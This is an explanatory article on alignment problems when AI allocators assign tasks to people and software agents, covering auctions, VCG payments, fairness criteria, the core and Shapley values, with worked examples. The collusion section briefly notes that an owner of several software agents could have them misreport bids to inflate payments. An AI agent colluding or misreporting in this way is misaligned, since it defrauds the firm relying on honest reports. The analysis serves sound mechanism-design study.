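# Alignment problems when an AI system assigns work to humans and other agents

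## What it means for an AI system to assign work

Task allocation means deciding who does which piece of work. Supervisors and dispatchers have long done this by hand, and software now does much of it. Ride-hailing and logistics companies use automated systems to divide jobs among drivers and set their order. Programs built on large language models break a project into steps and pass the steps to other programs or to people. Researchers have mostly discussed people delegating to AI agents, but Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, consider it just as relevant when AI agents delegate to one another and to people.

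The allocator is the system that decides which worker gets which task. A worker is a person, robot or software agent (a program that carries out multi-step work on its own) that can take on a task. A task is a unit of work that the allocator assigns whole to one worker. A task's burden is the time, effort, risk or unpleasantness it involves for the worker who does it. For a software agent, the burden is mostly computing time and fees. The same task can be a greater burden for one worker than for another. For example, handling the case of a family that speaks only Spanish is easier for a caseworker who speaks Spanish than for one who needs an interpreter.

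### The assignment problem

Write $x_{ij}=1$ if worker $i$ gets task $j$, and $x_{ij}=0$ if not. The allocator then has to solve

$$\max_{x}\ \sum_k w_k\,G_k(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_{ij}=1\ \text{for every task } j,\qquad x_{ij}\in\{0,1\},\qquad x_{ij}=0\ \text{if worker } i \text{ cannot do task } j.$$

Each $G_k(x)$ measures how well the assignment $x$ does on one goal, such as speed, quality or low cost. The objective weights $w_k$ set how much the allocator gives up on one goal to gain on another. The constraints ensure that every task goes to exactly one worker who can do it. Economists who study the fair division of chores use the same 0/1 variables, and so does *IEMAS* (2026), a system that routes requests among language-model agents.

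Weights are easier to judge as exchange rates, meaning the number of points an allocator must gain on one goal before it gives up one point of another. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) describes a system that auctions the steps of a reasoning problem to competing language models. A model's score is its estimated chance of success, corrected for overconfidence and raised to a power between 0 and 1, minus a number β times its cost on a scale from 0 to 1. If the power is 1 and β is 0.5, the setting that weights cost most heavily, the allocator must save 2 points of cost for each point of confidence it gives up. It must save 10 points at β = 0.1 and 1,000 at the default of 0.001. The three settings can send the same step to different models, and somebody has to choose between them because data on the models can't show which is right.

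*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI manager for mixed teams of people and software. The paper separates hard constraints, which must always hold, from soft ones, which the manager may break at a penalty. A soft constraint is in effect another weighted goal. The paper also lets the weights change over time, since the person who commissioned a project may decide halfway through that speed now matters more than cost.

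### Allocation by market

With ten workers and twenty tasks, the formula needs 200 figures for burden alone, and the workers hold much of that information. One way to collect it is a market, in which a manager announces a task, workers who could do it reply with bids, and the best bid wins. *Market-Based Multirobot Coordination* (Kalra, Zlot and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of robots that must visit sites on Mars using as little energy as possible. Travel costs a robot 2 dollars of virtual money per metre. One robot is 5 metres from a site and bids 10 dollars, another is 10 metres away and bids 20, and the nearer robot gets the job. The auctioneer doesn't need to know where the robots are. It can also set a reserve price of 50 dollars and reject any higher bid, which keeps robots from attempting sites that would add more than 25 metres to their route.

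*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes the standard version of this procedure, which lets computers in a network assign tasks to one another without a central controller. Smith tried it in a simulated network of sensors that tracked vehicle traffic. A computer with processing power but no sensors acted as a manager and broadcast an announcement. The announcement listed the eligibility requirements (having a sensor and being in a certain area), the information a bid had to contain (position, and the name and type of each sensor) and a deadline. Each sensor node ranked the announcements it had received by distance and bid to the nearest manager. The manager then picked a set of bidders that covered its area with a suitable mix of sensors. Managers and contractors thus chose each other by different criteria, and a contractor could split its task and become a manager in turn. The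 bids described the sensor nodes but included no price. Smith could assume they were accurate because the machines were parts of one system built to cooperate.

Robotics researchers kept that assumption when they took up the method. In *Sold!*, Gerkey and Matarić (2002) used a variant of Smith's protocol to auction tasks among physical robots, first in a box-pushing task and then in a longer experiment where tasks arrived at random. They assumed that "the robots are honest and cooperative", and justified this by pointing out that they had programmed the robots themselves. Kalra and colleagues note that some robot teams used an auction in which the winner's payment depends on the second-best bid, a rule meant to reward truthful bidding. If the designers have already made the robots truthful, this rule assigns tasks to the same robots as simpler rules would.

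Today's software agents have inherited the procedure. FIPA, a standards body for software agents, adopted the Contract Net, according to *COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025). In April 2025 Google introduced Agent2Agent, an open protocol through which agents from different makers can advertise their skills and exchange tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of the Contract Net for language models in which a bid includes an estimated completion time, a degree of confidence and the resources the agent would need. Tomašev and colleagues argue for decentralised market hubs in which people and AI agents bid for the same tasks.

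Gerkey and Matarić's assumption would no longer hold in such hubs, because people have interests of their own and an agent may work for an owner whose aims the manager does not know. Even a well-meaning agent may be wrong about how it will perform. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) tested six language models on software repairs and found that they misjudged both their chances of success and how much computing they would use.

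### Four ways to go wrong

Unfair burden arises when the allocator gives the heavy work to only a few workers. *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design* (Highsmith, 2026) cites a survey of child-welfare staff in which offices that matched cases to competence sent difficult cases to the same experienced caseworkers until those workers felt overwhelmed.

In a hidden trade-off, a system exchanges one goal for another at a rate nobody chose. If a delivery company gave its dispatch system weights for speed and cost but none for danger, the system would send riders through a storm to save a minute. A choice of units can also hide a trade-off. Kalra and colleagues describe a formula by Gerkey and Matarić that subtracts a robot's cost from the expected quality of its work, which assumes that one unit of quality is worth one unit of cost.

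A misreport is a false statement about cost, effort, ability or preference that changes the assignment or the pay. A worker who dislikes night shifts might claim that the shifts take twice as much effort as they really do, so that colleagues get them instead. A misreport can also be unintentional. An overconfident language model that overstates its chance of success can win a task it will fail, which leaves the allocator no better off than if the model had lied.

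The remaining problem concerns coalitions, groups of participants who could work together without the rest. If two agents earn nearly all of a three-agent team's income but each member receives a third, the two would do better to leave and serve the client themselves. So whether a team stays together depends on how it divides the gains as well as on who does what. Game theorists have two standard tools for this question. The core is the set of divisions that no coalition could beat by leaving. Under the Shapley value, each participant receives its average contribution over all orders in which the team could have formed.

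### Why these are alignment problems

An AI system is aligned, roughly, if it does what the people who rely on it want. The usual worry is that designers give the system an imperfect or incomplete objective and the system pursues it. Tomašev and colleagues call this reward misspecification and treat it as a new form of the principal–agent problem, the old problem of having to delegate work to someone with different motives.

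*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to study how much harm an incomplete objective can do. In the model, people care about many attributes of the world, resources are limited, and the machine's objective includes only some of those attributes. The paper gives the exact conditions under which optimising any such objective indefinitely drives people's overall utility arbitrarily low. The same intuition applies to assigning work. If the objective counts delivery times but not fatigue, the allocator has no reason to preserve rest that it could trade for speed, and a better optimiser will find more of that rest to cut.

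Unfair burden and hidden trade-offs fit this pattern closely. Masters and colleagues model a manager whose reward follows the preferences of the stakeholder who set the goal, while each worker has a separate reward. Such a manager could satisfy the stakeholder completely and still exhaust a worker. Masters and colleagues propose adding fairness criteria to the manager's objective, alongside efficiency and quality. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell likewise found that people do better if the objective can refer to everything they care about, or if people can revise it as they go.

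A fuller objective does not prevent misreporting and can make it worse. If the objective counts burden, a worker can get lighter work by overstating it. The allocator may then have exactly the right goals and optimise them without error, but use false figures. Coalitions are a further complication because participants want different things. An assignment can meet the objective of maximising total gain and still give some participants good reason to leave.

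These problems are older than AI. Human managers overload willing workers and believe flattering estimates, and much of the relevant theory comes from economics. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) dates the classic payment rules that make honesty the best policy to 1961–1973. But a human supervisor who knows that a worker has just come back from sick leave can go easy on that worker without any rule about sick leave. An automated allocator considers such things only if someone has given it the information and a reason to use it. Tomašev and colleagues report a growing literature that links algorithmic management to stress, health risks and worse jobs, and conclude that current systems do not take human welfare into account.

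### Balance, envy-freeness, maximin share and strategyproofness

Adding fairness to the objective requires a definition of fairness, and the common definitions conflict. Balance requires that workers receive equal numbers of tasks or equal total workloads. Envy-freeness requires that no worker would prefer another worker's share. A worker's maximin share is the best share she could guarantee herself if she divided all the tasks into as many bundles as there are workers and then picked last. Since she would expect to get the heaviest bundle, she would make that bundle as light as possible. An assignment passes the maximin test if no worker bears more than her own maximin share.

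Suppose two caseworkers, Anna and Ben, must share one hard case and three easy ones. The office rates the hard case at 3 hours and each easy case at 1. Those figures are right for Anna. For Ben, each easy case is also 1 hour, but the hard case would be equivalent to 6. If Anna had to divide the work into two bundles and pick last, she would put the hard case in one and the easy cases in the other, so her maximin share is 3 hours. Ben would divide the work the same way, and his maximin share is 6 hours.

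| Assignment | Equal number of cases? | Equal workload, by the office's ratings? | Free of envy? | Within maximin shares? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: hard and one easy. Ben: two easy | Yes | No (4 and 2) | No, Anna envies Ben | No, Anna bears 4 |
| Ben: hard. Anna: three easy | No | Yes (3 and 3) | No, Ben envies Anna | Yes |
| Anna: hard. Ben: three easy | No | Yes (3 and 3) | Yes | Yes |

Highsmith points out that a caseworker can check whether assignments are balanced because she can see how many cases her colleagues get. She can't see what they prefer, and most other fairness criteria in economics depend on preferences. The second row shows the drawback of such a simple criterion, since the assignments are balanced but Ben carries twice Anna's load.

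Envy-freeness takes account of what the work is like for each worker, but *Fairness Criteria for Allocating Indivisible Chores* (2021) notes that an envy-free assignment is not guaranteed when tasks cannot be split. If there are two workers and one unpleasant task, whoever gets the task envies the other. A weaker standard is the maximin share, the most work a worker would have to bear if she divided the tasks into bundles as evenly as she could and picked last. With a single task, the last to pick may be left with it however the bundles are divided, so the worker who gets it has no complaint by this standard. Occasionally no assignment meets even this standard for everyone. *An Algorithmic Framework for Approximating Maximin Share Allocation of Chores* (2019) shows that there is always an assignment in which no worker bears more than 11/9 of her maximin share, or about 22 per cent more than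 the share itself.

Strategyproofness is a different kind of property. The other three describe a finished assignment, while strategyproofness describes a mechanism, the rule that turns workers' reports into an assignment and, where there is money, into payments. A mechanism is strategyproof, or truthful, if no worker can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Let $c_i$ be worker $i$'s true burdens, $c_i'$ any false report, $c_{-i}$ the reports of everyone else, and $M$ the mechanism. Without payments, the condition is

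$$c_i\big(M(c_i,c_{-i})\big)\ \le\ c_i\big(M(c_i',c_{-i})\big).$$

One rule gives the hard case to whoever reports the smaller burden for it, and the three easy cases to the other person. This seems considerate, and it produces the last row of the table. But if Anna's true burden for the hard case were 5 hours, she could report 7, pass the case to Ben, and bear 3 hours instead. A second rule lets Anna pick any two cases and gives Ben the rest. It is strategyproof, meaning that neither of them can gain by lying. But Anna takes two easy cases, leaving Ben with what he considers 7 hours of work, which exceeds even his maximin share.

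The conflict between honesty and fairness is general. Aziz, Li and Wu (2019), in *Strategyproof and Approximately Maxmin Fair Share Allocation of Chores*, proved that no strategyproof rule without payments or randomness can guarantee to keep everyone below 4/3 of their maximin share, so the best possible guarantee worsens from 22 per cent above that share to at least 33 per cent. Highsmith similarly proved that when tasks arrive over time, no mechanism can be strategyproof, balance the work in the long run, and always produce an assignment in which no reshuffling could help one worker without harming another.

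## A worked example: two people, one machine and two tasks

All four problems can arise in a team of three. Suppose a consulting firm sends a client one report a day, which one worker has to write and another has to check. The firm can use two people, Ana and Ben, and a machine that an outside company owns and rents out by the task. The allocator is a program that runs each morning.

The table below gives each worker's cost for each task. A cost of 6 means the worker would do the task for a payment of 6 but not for less. The machine's figures include the cost of correcting its mistakes.

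| | Cost of writing | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 5 |
| Ben | 8 | 4 |
| Machine | 3 | 9 |

Each worker can take at most one task a day, which leaves six possible plans.

| Writes | Checks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Ben | 7 |
| Machine | Ana | 8 |
| Ana | Ben | 10 |
| Ben | Ana | 13 |
| Ana | Machine | 15 |
| Ben | Machine | 17 |

An allocator that minimises total cost assigns the writing to the machine and the checking to Ben. Ana is the second-cheapest worker at both tasks, so she gets neither.

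### Sharing the burden

Over 20 working days, the plan with the lowest total cost comes to 140. Under this plan, Ben does every check and carries a burden of 80, while Ana carries none. If they check on alternate days, the total rises by about 7 per cent to 150, because each of Ana's ten days adds 1 more than the same day would with Ben.

| Checking rota | Ana's burden | Ben's burden | Machine's cost | Total |
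|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben 20 days | 0 | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| Ana 9 days, Ben 11 | 45 | 44 | 60 | 149 |
| Ana 10 days, Ben 10 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 150 |

If Ana and Ben each do ten days of checking, Ana bears more of the burden because checking is harder for her. The firm could even out the burden by giving her nine days and Ben eleven, but Ben would then envy Ana because he would rather have her nine days than his eleven. A rota of ten days each is free of envy because the days are interchangeable, so neither would prefer the other's share.

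To get either rota, the firm has to make the allocator take account of the gap between the two burdens. One way is to add a charge to the total cost for every unit of the gap. Moving one day from Ben to Ana adds 1 to the total cost before the charge and narrows the gap by 9, because Ben's burden falls by 4 and Ana's rises by 5. If the charge is below 1/9 per unit, Ben keeps all 20 days. Just above 1/9, the allocator moves eight days at once, and above 1/7 it moves a ninth. A manager who doubled the charge from 0.05 to 0.10 to help Ben would therefore see no change, but raising it to 0.15 would cut Ben's days from 20 to 11.

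### A weight on dislike

The costs so far leave out how much people dislike the work. Suppose that on a ten-point scale Ben's dislike of checking is 3 and Ana's is 1, and that neither of them minds writing. The allocator multiplies dislike by an objective weight $w$ and adds the result to the cost. Checking then counts as $4+3w$ for Ben and $5+w$ for Ana. The two are equal when

$$4+3w = 5+w,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=0.5.$$

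Ben does the checking when $w$ is below 0.5, and Ana does it when $w$ is between 0.5 and 7. At $w=0.5$, the allocator gives 1 unit of cost the same weight as 2 points of dislike, and switching from Ben to Ana adds 1 unit of cost and removes 2 points of dislike. At $w=0.1$, the switch would have to remove 10 points to justify the added cost, so Ben keeps the task. Above $w=7$, the allocator would have Ana write and the machine check, at a cost of 15 instead of 8, to save Ana 1 point of dislike.

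If the firm collects no data on dislike, the effect is the same as setting $w$ to 0, and Ben checks every report, even if nobody at the firm decided to ignore his dislike. The effective weight can also change by accident. Suppose $w$ is 0.1 and the firm replaces its ten-point survey with a hundred-point one, on which Ben answers 30 and Ana 10. Checking now counts as 7 for Ben and 6 for Ana, so the task passes to Ana although neither $w$ nor anyone's feelings have changed.

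Counting dislike also gives people a reason to exaggerate it. At $w=0.3$, checking counts as 4.9 for Ben and 5.3 for Ana, so Ben gets the task. If he reports a dislike of 5 instead of 3, his figure rises to 5.5 and Ana gets the task instead.

### Paying workers what they bid

The same difficulty arises with costs when the allocator has to ask for them. In a version that again ignores dislike, the workers submit bids, the allocator picks the plan with the lowest total, and the firm pays each chosen worker what they bid. If everyone bids honestly, Ben receives 4 for work that costs him 4, and gains nothing. If he bids 4.99 instead, the plan with him totals 7.99 and the plan with Ana totals 8, so he keeps the task and gains 0.99. He therefore does best to bid just under 5.

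The machine's owner can do the same. Without the machine, the cheapest plan has Ana write and Ben check, for 10. If Ben honestly bids 4, the machine keeps the writing at any bid below 6, which is twice its true cost. Both can also exaggerate at once. If the owner bids 5.99 and Ben bids 4.99, the total is 10.98, and replacing either the machine or Ben with Ana would raise it to 10.99.

The firm still gets the cheapest team in that case, but only because both bidders guessed well. If Ben believed checking cost Ana 6, he might bid 5.50. Ana would then get the task, the true cost of the day's work would rise from 7 to 8, and Ben would lose the job he was best suited to do.

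In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, Vickrey (1961) analysed this kind of guessing. In an ordinary sealed-bid sale, bidders who offer all that the item is worth to them gain nothing by winning, and those who offer less may be outbid. The best bid therefore depends on what rivals are likely to bid. If there are $N$ bidders, and they all know that each bidder's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, each does best to offer $(N-1)/N$ of what the item is worth to them. With two bidders, each would offer half. The bidder with the highest value still wins. But if the bidders differ in ways they all know about, the item can go to someone who values it less.

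Vickrey's remedy was to separate the price from the winner's bid. In a sale, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In a purchase, the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid. Ben would win the checking task with his bid of 4 and receive 5, the amount Ana bid. A higher bid could lose him the job but could not raise his pay. A bid below 4 would change the result only if it won him the job at a price below his cost.

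### Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments

Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended this idea from single items to joint decisions. Groves's *Incentives in Teams* (1973) considers a conglomerate whose head coordinates several partly independent units and depends on their managers for information. Groves found a set of pay rules under which the managers report accurately and make the best decisions for the whole conglomerate.

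In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, the allocator chooses the plan $x^*$ with the lowest total reported cost. It then works out what the job would have cost without each worker. Let $c_j(x^*)$ be worker $j$'s reported cost under the chosen plan, and let $C_{-i}$ be the cost of the cheapest plan that does not use worker $i$. Worker $i$ receives

$$p_i = C_{-i}-\sum_{j\ne i}c_j(x^*).$$

| Worker | Cheapest plan without this worker | Others' cost in the chosen plan | Payment | Own cost | Gain |
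|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 10 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben | 8 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Ana | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each gain equals the amount that the person or machine saves the team. Without the machine, the work would cost 10 instead of 7, so its owner gains 3. Ben saves the team 1 and gains 1. The cost would be the same without Ana, so she gains nothing.

To see why lying no longer pays, subtract Ben's true cost from his payment. Whatever plan $x$ the allocator chooses, his gain is

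$$C_{-\text{Ben}}-\Big(c_{\text{Ben}}(x)+\sum_{j\ne \text{Ben}}c_j(x)\Big).$$

Ben cannot influence the first term, because the allocator calculates it without his bids. The expression in brackets is the total cost of the plan, with his own cost counted at its true value. He therefore gains most when that total is lowest, and if he reports honestly, the allocator picks the plan that minimizes it. The argument still holds if the others lie, with their reported costs in place of their true ones.

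Ben does not gain from any of the following false claims. If he claims that checking costs him 4.90, he still receives 5. If he claims 5.50, Ana gets the task and he loses his gain of 1. If he claims that writing costs him nothing, the allocator has him write and Ana check. It then pays him 8 minus Ana's 5, or 3, for a task that really costs him 8.

In this team, two separate second-price auctions would have produced the same payments, because the machine is cheapest at writing, Ben is cheapest at checking, and Ana comes second at both. Separate auctions fail when one worker is cheapest at both tasks. If the machine could check for 2 instead of 9, it would win both auctions, though it has time for only one task. The VCG rule compares whole plans, so it would still assign writing to the machine and checking to Ben.

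The rule removes the reason to lie, but it cannot correct honest mistakes. Suppose the machine's software wrongly estimates its cost of checking at 0. The allocator would have Ana write and the machine check, at a total cost that appears to be 6 but is really 15. The machine's owner would receive 4 for a task that costs 9. Fradkin and Krishnan found that language models misjudge their own costs and chances of success, so such models could cause similar losses even in an auction where every bidder is honest.

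### What honesty costs the firm

The firm pays 11 for work that costs 7. The extra 4 is what it pays to get honest bids, and 3 of that goes to the machine's owner. Paying workers what they bid might have saved almost nothing, since well-informed bidders would have charged 10.98. Vickrey found a similar result for sales. When bidders were evenly matched, the average price was the same whether the winner paid the highest or the second-highest bid.

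The bill can still be too high for the firm to accept. If the client pays 10 for the report, it is worth producing, because it costs only 7. But the firm would lose 1 and would do better to turn the client away. Vickrey called this kind of shortfall the basic drawback of a related scheme, in which a public agency buys a good from all its suppliers and sells it on. He looked for cheaper versions, but each seemed to him either to need outside information about the right price or to give participants a reason to misreport again.

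Novikov states the general result that, if workers' possible costs vary widely enough, only mechanisms in the VCG family both choose the best plan and are strategyproof. Within that family, the firm can charge a worker any sum that does not depend on the worker's own report. A fee of 2 from each of the three would raise 6, more than enough to cover the gap of 4. But Ana would pay 2 and get nothing in return, and Ben would end up 1 worse off, so both would refuse to take part.

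A weaker standard of honesty helps only partly. Under this standard, telling the truth need only be a worker's best choice on average, given the others' likely costs and assuming they are honest too. According to Novikov, the budget can then balance, but generally not if everyone is free to stay out. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a precise version of this for one buyer and one seller who don't know each other's valuations. If the ranges of possible valuations overlap, no mechanism can guarantee honest reporting, voluntary participation, a balanced budget and a trade whenever one is worthwhile.

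The VCG rule also works only when the objective is to minimize total cost, or a weighted total of costs. If several machines instead have to finish a shared workload as early as possible, a rule that ensures truthful reports can make them finish much later than they otherwise could.

Payment does change the problem of burden. Over 20 days Ben still does all the checking, but he receives 100 for a burden of 80. Some people would consider that fair, and Ana might envy him the work. An employer that pays fixed salaries cannot compensate Ben in this way. It could use a fixed rota instead. Because the rota doesn't depend on what anyone reports, nobody has a reason to lie, but it also can't use what the workers know about their own burdens.

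### Collusion between workers

A strategyproof mechanism protects the firm against workers who lie on their own. Suppose instead that Ana and Ben make a deal, and Ana claims that checking costs her 9 rather than 5. The cheapest plan is still for the machine to write and Ben to check. But without Ben, the allocator would now have to use the machine for 3 and Ana for 9, a total of 12. Ben's payment is therefore $12-3=9$. The machine still receives 6, so the firm's bill rises from 11 to 15.

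Ben now gains 5 a day instead of 1. If he gives 2 of that to Ana, both are better off than if she had told the truth. Ana risks nothing, because she had no work to lose. The right workers still do the right tasks, and the only evidence of the lie is in Ana's losing bid, so a manager who checked only the quality of the reports and who produced them would notice nothing.

Vickrey knew about this weakness. His argument for honest bidding assumed "the absence of collusion among bidders". He noted that in his scheme for a public agency, suppliers who distort their reports in certain ways gain nothing directly but raise the payments to others, so suppliers have a common interest in distorting their reports. He also observed that the scheme gives suppliers a reason to merge into larger units. With software agents, a single owner may control several bidders from the start and would not need a side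 payment to get them to collude.

How much the firm can lose depends on its alternatives. If Ana claims 12 or more for checking, the best plan without Ben has Ana write and the machine check, for a total of 15, so Ben's payment stops rising at 12. A reserve price sets a tighter limit. If an outside contractor would check the report for 6, the firm can refuse to pay anyone more than 6 for checking. But the firm has to learn the contractor's price from someone other than Ana and Ben, so the reserve price is an example of the outside information Vickrey had in mind.

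The firm can cheat too. If it invented a rival who would do the checking for 4.10, it could pay Ben 4.10 instead of 5. Vickrey discussed how a seller could use such a fake bid to push up the price in a sale. He proposed that a trustworthy third party receive and certify all the bids, and that the winner see the second-best one. A worker who bids through an automated allocator needs the same assurance, because bidding honestly only makes sense if the prices are genuine.

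### The core

Ana and Ben's deal was a coalition within the team. A coalition can also leave.

Let $v(S)$ be what a coalition $S$ can earn without the others, after it has covered its members' costs. This depends on the alternatives that its members have. A robotaxi company that can start an app of its own, for example, has a stronger claim on the income of a shared platform than one that can't. Let $N$ be the whole group, and let $x_i$ be participant $i$'s share of the earnings. The division is in the core if

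$$\sum_{i\in N}x_i=v(N)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{i\in S}x_i\ \ge\ v(S)\ \text{ for every coalition } S.$$

The first condition means that the shares add up to everything the group earns, and the second means that no coalition gains by leaving. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) traces the idea to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who described it in 1881, and to Donald Gillies, who brought it into game theory in 1959.

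Suppose the firm earns 12 if it has at least one worker and nothing otherwise, and a worker without the firm also earns nothing. If Ana is the only worker available, every split of the 12 is in the core, even 12 and 0, because neither side would earn more by leaving. The core therefore doesn't narrow the range of possible wages when each side earns nothing without the other.

Now add a machine that can replace Ana at the same cost. The firm needs only one of them, so the total is still 12. The firm and Ana could earn 12 without the machine, so their shares must add up to at least 12, which leaves nothing for the machine. The firm and the machine could also earn 12 without Ana, which leaves nothing for her. The only division in the core gives the firm 12 and the workers nothing beyond their costs.

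Competition gives the same result. If the firm offers Ana 6, the machine's owner can offer to do the work for 5, Ana can reply with 4, and so on down to 0. Serrano describes a general version for economies in which people exchange goods, where the core shrinks towards the outcomes of a competitive market as the number of participants grows. Here one substitute is enough. Ana's work is as good as before and the machine has added nothing to the total, but she can no longer hold out for a share.

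### The Shapley value

Under the Shapley value, each participant's share of the same 12 is the amount they add to the group's earnings when they join, averaged over all the orders in which the participants could join one at a time. With only the firm and Ana, whoever joins second adds 12, so each gets 6. Adding the machine raises the number of possible orders from two to six.

| Order of arrival | Firm adds | Ana adds | Machine adds |
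|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, Ana, machine | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Firm, machine, Ana | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Ana, firm, machine | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana, machine, firm | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Machine, firm, Ana | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Machine, Ana, firm | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 8 | 2 | 2 |

The firm adds 12 unless it comes first, so it receives 8. Ana adds 12 only if she comes straight after the firm and before the machine, which happens in one order out of six. For a group of $n$ participants, the general formula is

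$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S)-v(S\setminus\{i\})\big].$$

The bracketed term is what $i$ adds to the rest of coalition $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the other members of $S$ arrive before $i$.

The case for this formula rests on a theorem in Shapley (1953), *A value for n-person games*. Lloyd Shapley showed that it is the only rule that satisfies a short list of requirements. Serrano gives four:

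- Efficiency: the shares add up to what the whole group earns.
- Symmetry: two participants who add the same amount to every coalition receive the same share.
- Dummy player: someone who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.
- Additivity: if the group has two separate contracts, a participant's share of the combined earnings equals the sum of the shares from each.

Shapley himself counted three axioms, because his first covers both efficiency and dummy players, as the entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics shows.

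Additivity is the hardest of the four axioms to defend as fair, and Serrano regards it mainly as a mathematical convenience. In 1985, Peyton Young replaced additivity and the dummy axiom with the requirement that a participant's pay depend only on their own contributions. If Ana adds the same amount to every coalition in two different firms, she should earn the same in both. The Shapley value is still the only rule that meets this requirement along with efficiency and symmetry.

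Shapley also assumed that utility is objective and transferable, meaning that participants can measure their gains in a common unit and pass them to one another. Money comes close to meeting this assumption, but the firm cannot transfer some of Ben's tiredness to someone else, even though it can pay him for a hard day.

The result also depends on who counts as a participant. Ana's share of 2 assumes that the machine belongs to an outside company with a claim of its own. If the firm buys the machine, it can earn 12 alone, so Ana adds nothing and her Shapley value falls to 0. If Ana owns the machine instead, there are again two parties who need each other, and she receives 6. If Ana and the machine's owner are separate but agree to bargain as one, they receive 6 between them, compared with 4 if they bargain separately. Their agreement also changes the core, because the firm can no longer play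 one worker against the other, and every split of the 12 becomes stable again.

Without such an agreement, the Shapley division of 8, 2 and 2 is not stable. The firm and Ana together receive 10, but they could earn 12 without the machine, so the firm could offer Ana 3, keep 9, and leave the machine with nothing. Serrano treats the core as a prediction of what people will accept when they are free to form any group, and the Shapley value as a recommendation about what they deserve. The Shapley division would need some protection against deals like the one between the firm and Ana, such as a contract that binds the firm to both workers.

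Contributions in this sense can differ widely from size or effort. Serrano gives the example of a parliament with 100 seats, where 51 votes are enough to pass a law. If two parties have 48 seats each and four parties have one seat each, the Shapley value gives each large party 0.3 of the total power and each small party 0.1. Each small party has a forty-eighth of a large party's seats but a third of its power, because the large parties have to compete for the small party's vote.

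### A team with an empty core

Sometimes no division is stable. Suppose three partners earn 12 together, any two of them earn 9, and one alone earns nothing. They earn most by staying together, and an equal split gives them 4 each. But any two partners then receive 8 between them and could earn 9 by leaving the third.

Other splits fail too. If the first two leave and take 4.5 each, the third has nothing and can offer one of them 5, keeping 4. The partner who lost out can then make a better offer. To stop all such deals, each of the three pairs would have to receive at least 9, for a total of 27. But every partner belongs to two pairs, so the three pairs together receive twice the group's earnings, or 24. Since 24 is less than 27, the core is empty.

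A general test tells when this happens. Olga Bondareva published it in Russian in 1963, and Shapley (1967), in *On balanced sets and cores*, also proved it. Give each coalition $S$ a weight $\lambda_S$ between 0 and 1, so that for every participant the weights of all the coalitions that include that participant add up to 1. The core contains at least one division if and only if, for every such set of weights,

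$$\sum_S \lambda_S\,v(S)\ \le\ v(N).$$

Serrano reads the weights as a timetable. Each participant has one unit of time, and a coalition earns in proportion to the time its members spend in it together. If the partners work in pairs and each partner splits their time equally between two pairs, they earn $\tfrac12\cdot9+\tfrac12\cdot9+\tfrac12\cdot9=13.5$, which is more than the 12 they earn as a group. The firm with two interchangeable workers passes the test. The same timetable earns it $\tfrac12\cdot12+\tfrac12\cdot12+\tfrac12\cdot0=12$, which is what the whole group earns.

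The test also shows what would keep the partners together. If the three earned 13.5 together, a split of 4.5 each would be stable, so an outside subsidy of 1.5 would be enough. An exit fee of 1 would also work, because a departing pair would then keep only 8. The fee costs nothing while everyone stays, but it also traps partners who have good reasons to leave.

Larger groups can be just as unstable. In another of Serrano's parliaments, one party has 35 seats and five parties have 13 each. If the large party takes everything, the five small ones can combine against it and take a fifth each. The large party can then win over two of them by offering each a third and keeping the remaining third. That arrangement is open to a new offer too. The Shapley value still assigns definite shares, a third to the large party and 2/15 to each small one, but no coalition has to accept them.

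### Convex games

There is a large class of teams in which the Shapley value is also stable. A game is convex if a newcomer adds at least as much to a larger team as to any smaller team within it. In symbols, for any two coalitions $S$ and $T$,

$$v(S\cup T)+v(S\cap T)\ \ge\ v(S)+v(T).$$

Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, proved that the core of a convex game has a regular shape with the Shapley value at its centre, and he published the result in a journal in 1971. To see why the value is in the core, suppose the participants arrive one at a time, in any order, and each receives what he or she adds on arrival. When a member of a coalition arrives, all the members who come earlier in the order are already there, perhaps along with some outsiders. In a convex game, the outsiders cannot reduce what the newcomer adds. The coalition's members therefore receive at least as much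 in total as the coalition could earn on its own, so the division is in the core. The Shapley value is the average of these divisions over all orders, and an average of divisions in the core is also in the core.

The example of the three partners shows how much depends on what pairs can earn. The whole group earns 12 in each case, so each partner's Shapley value is always 4.

| Any pair earns | Second partner adds | Third partner adds | Convex? | Is 4 each in the core? |
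|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | No | Yes, as the only stable division |
| 9 | 9 | 3 | No | No, the core is empty |

Convexity is sufficient for the Shapley value to be in the core, but the middle row shows that it is not necessary. Inarra and Usategui (1993) described two broader classes of games, which they called average convex and partially average convex, in which the Shapley value is also in the core. The firm with two interchangeable workers fails in a different way. Ana adds 12 to the firm alone but nothing to the firm and the machine together, so the game is not convex. Its core contains a division, but the Shapley value is a different one.

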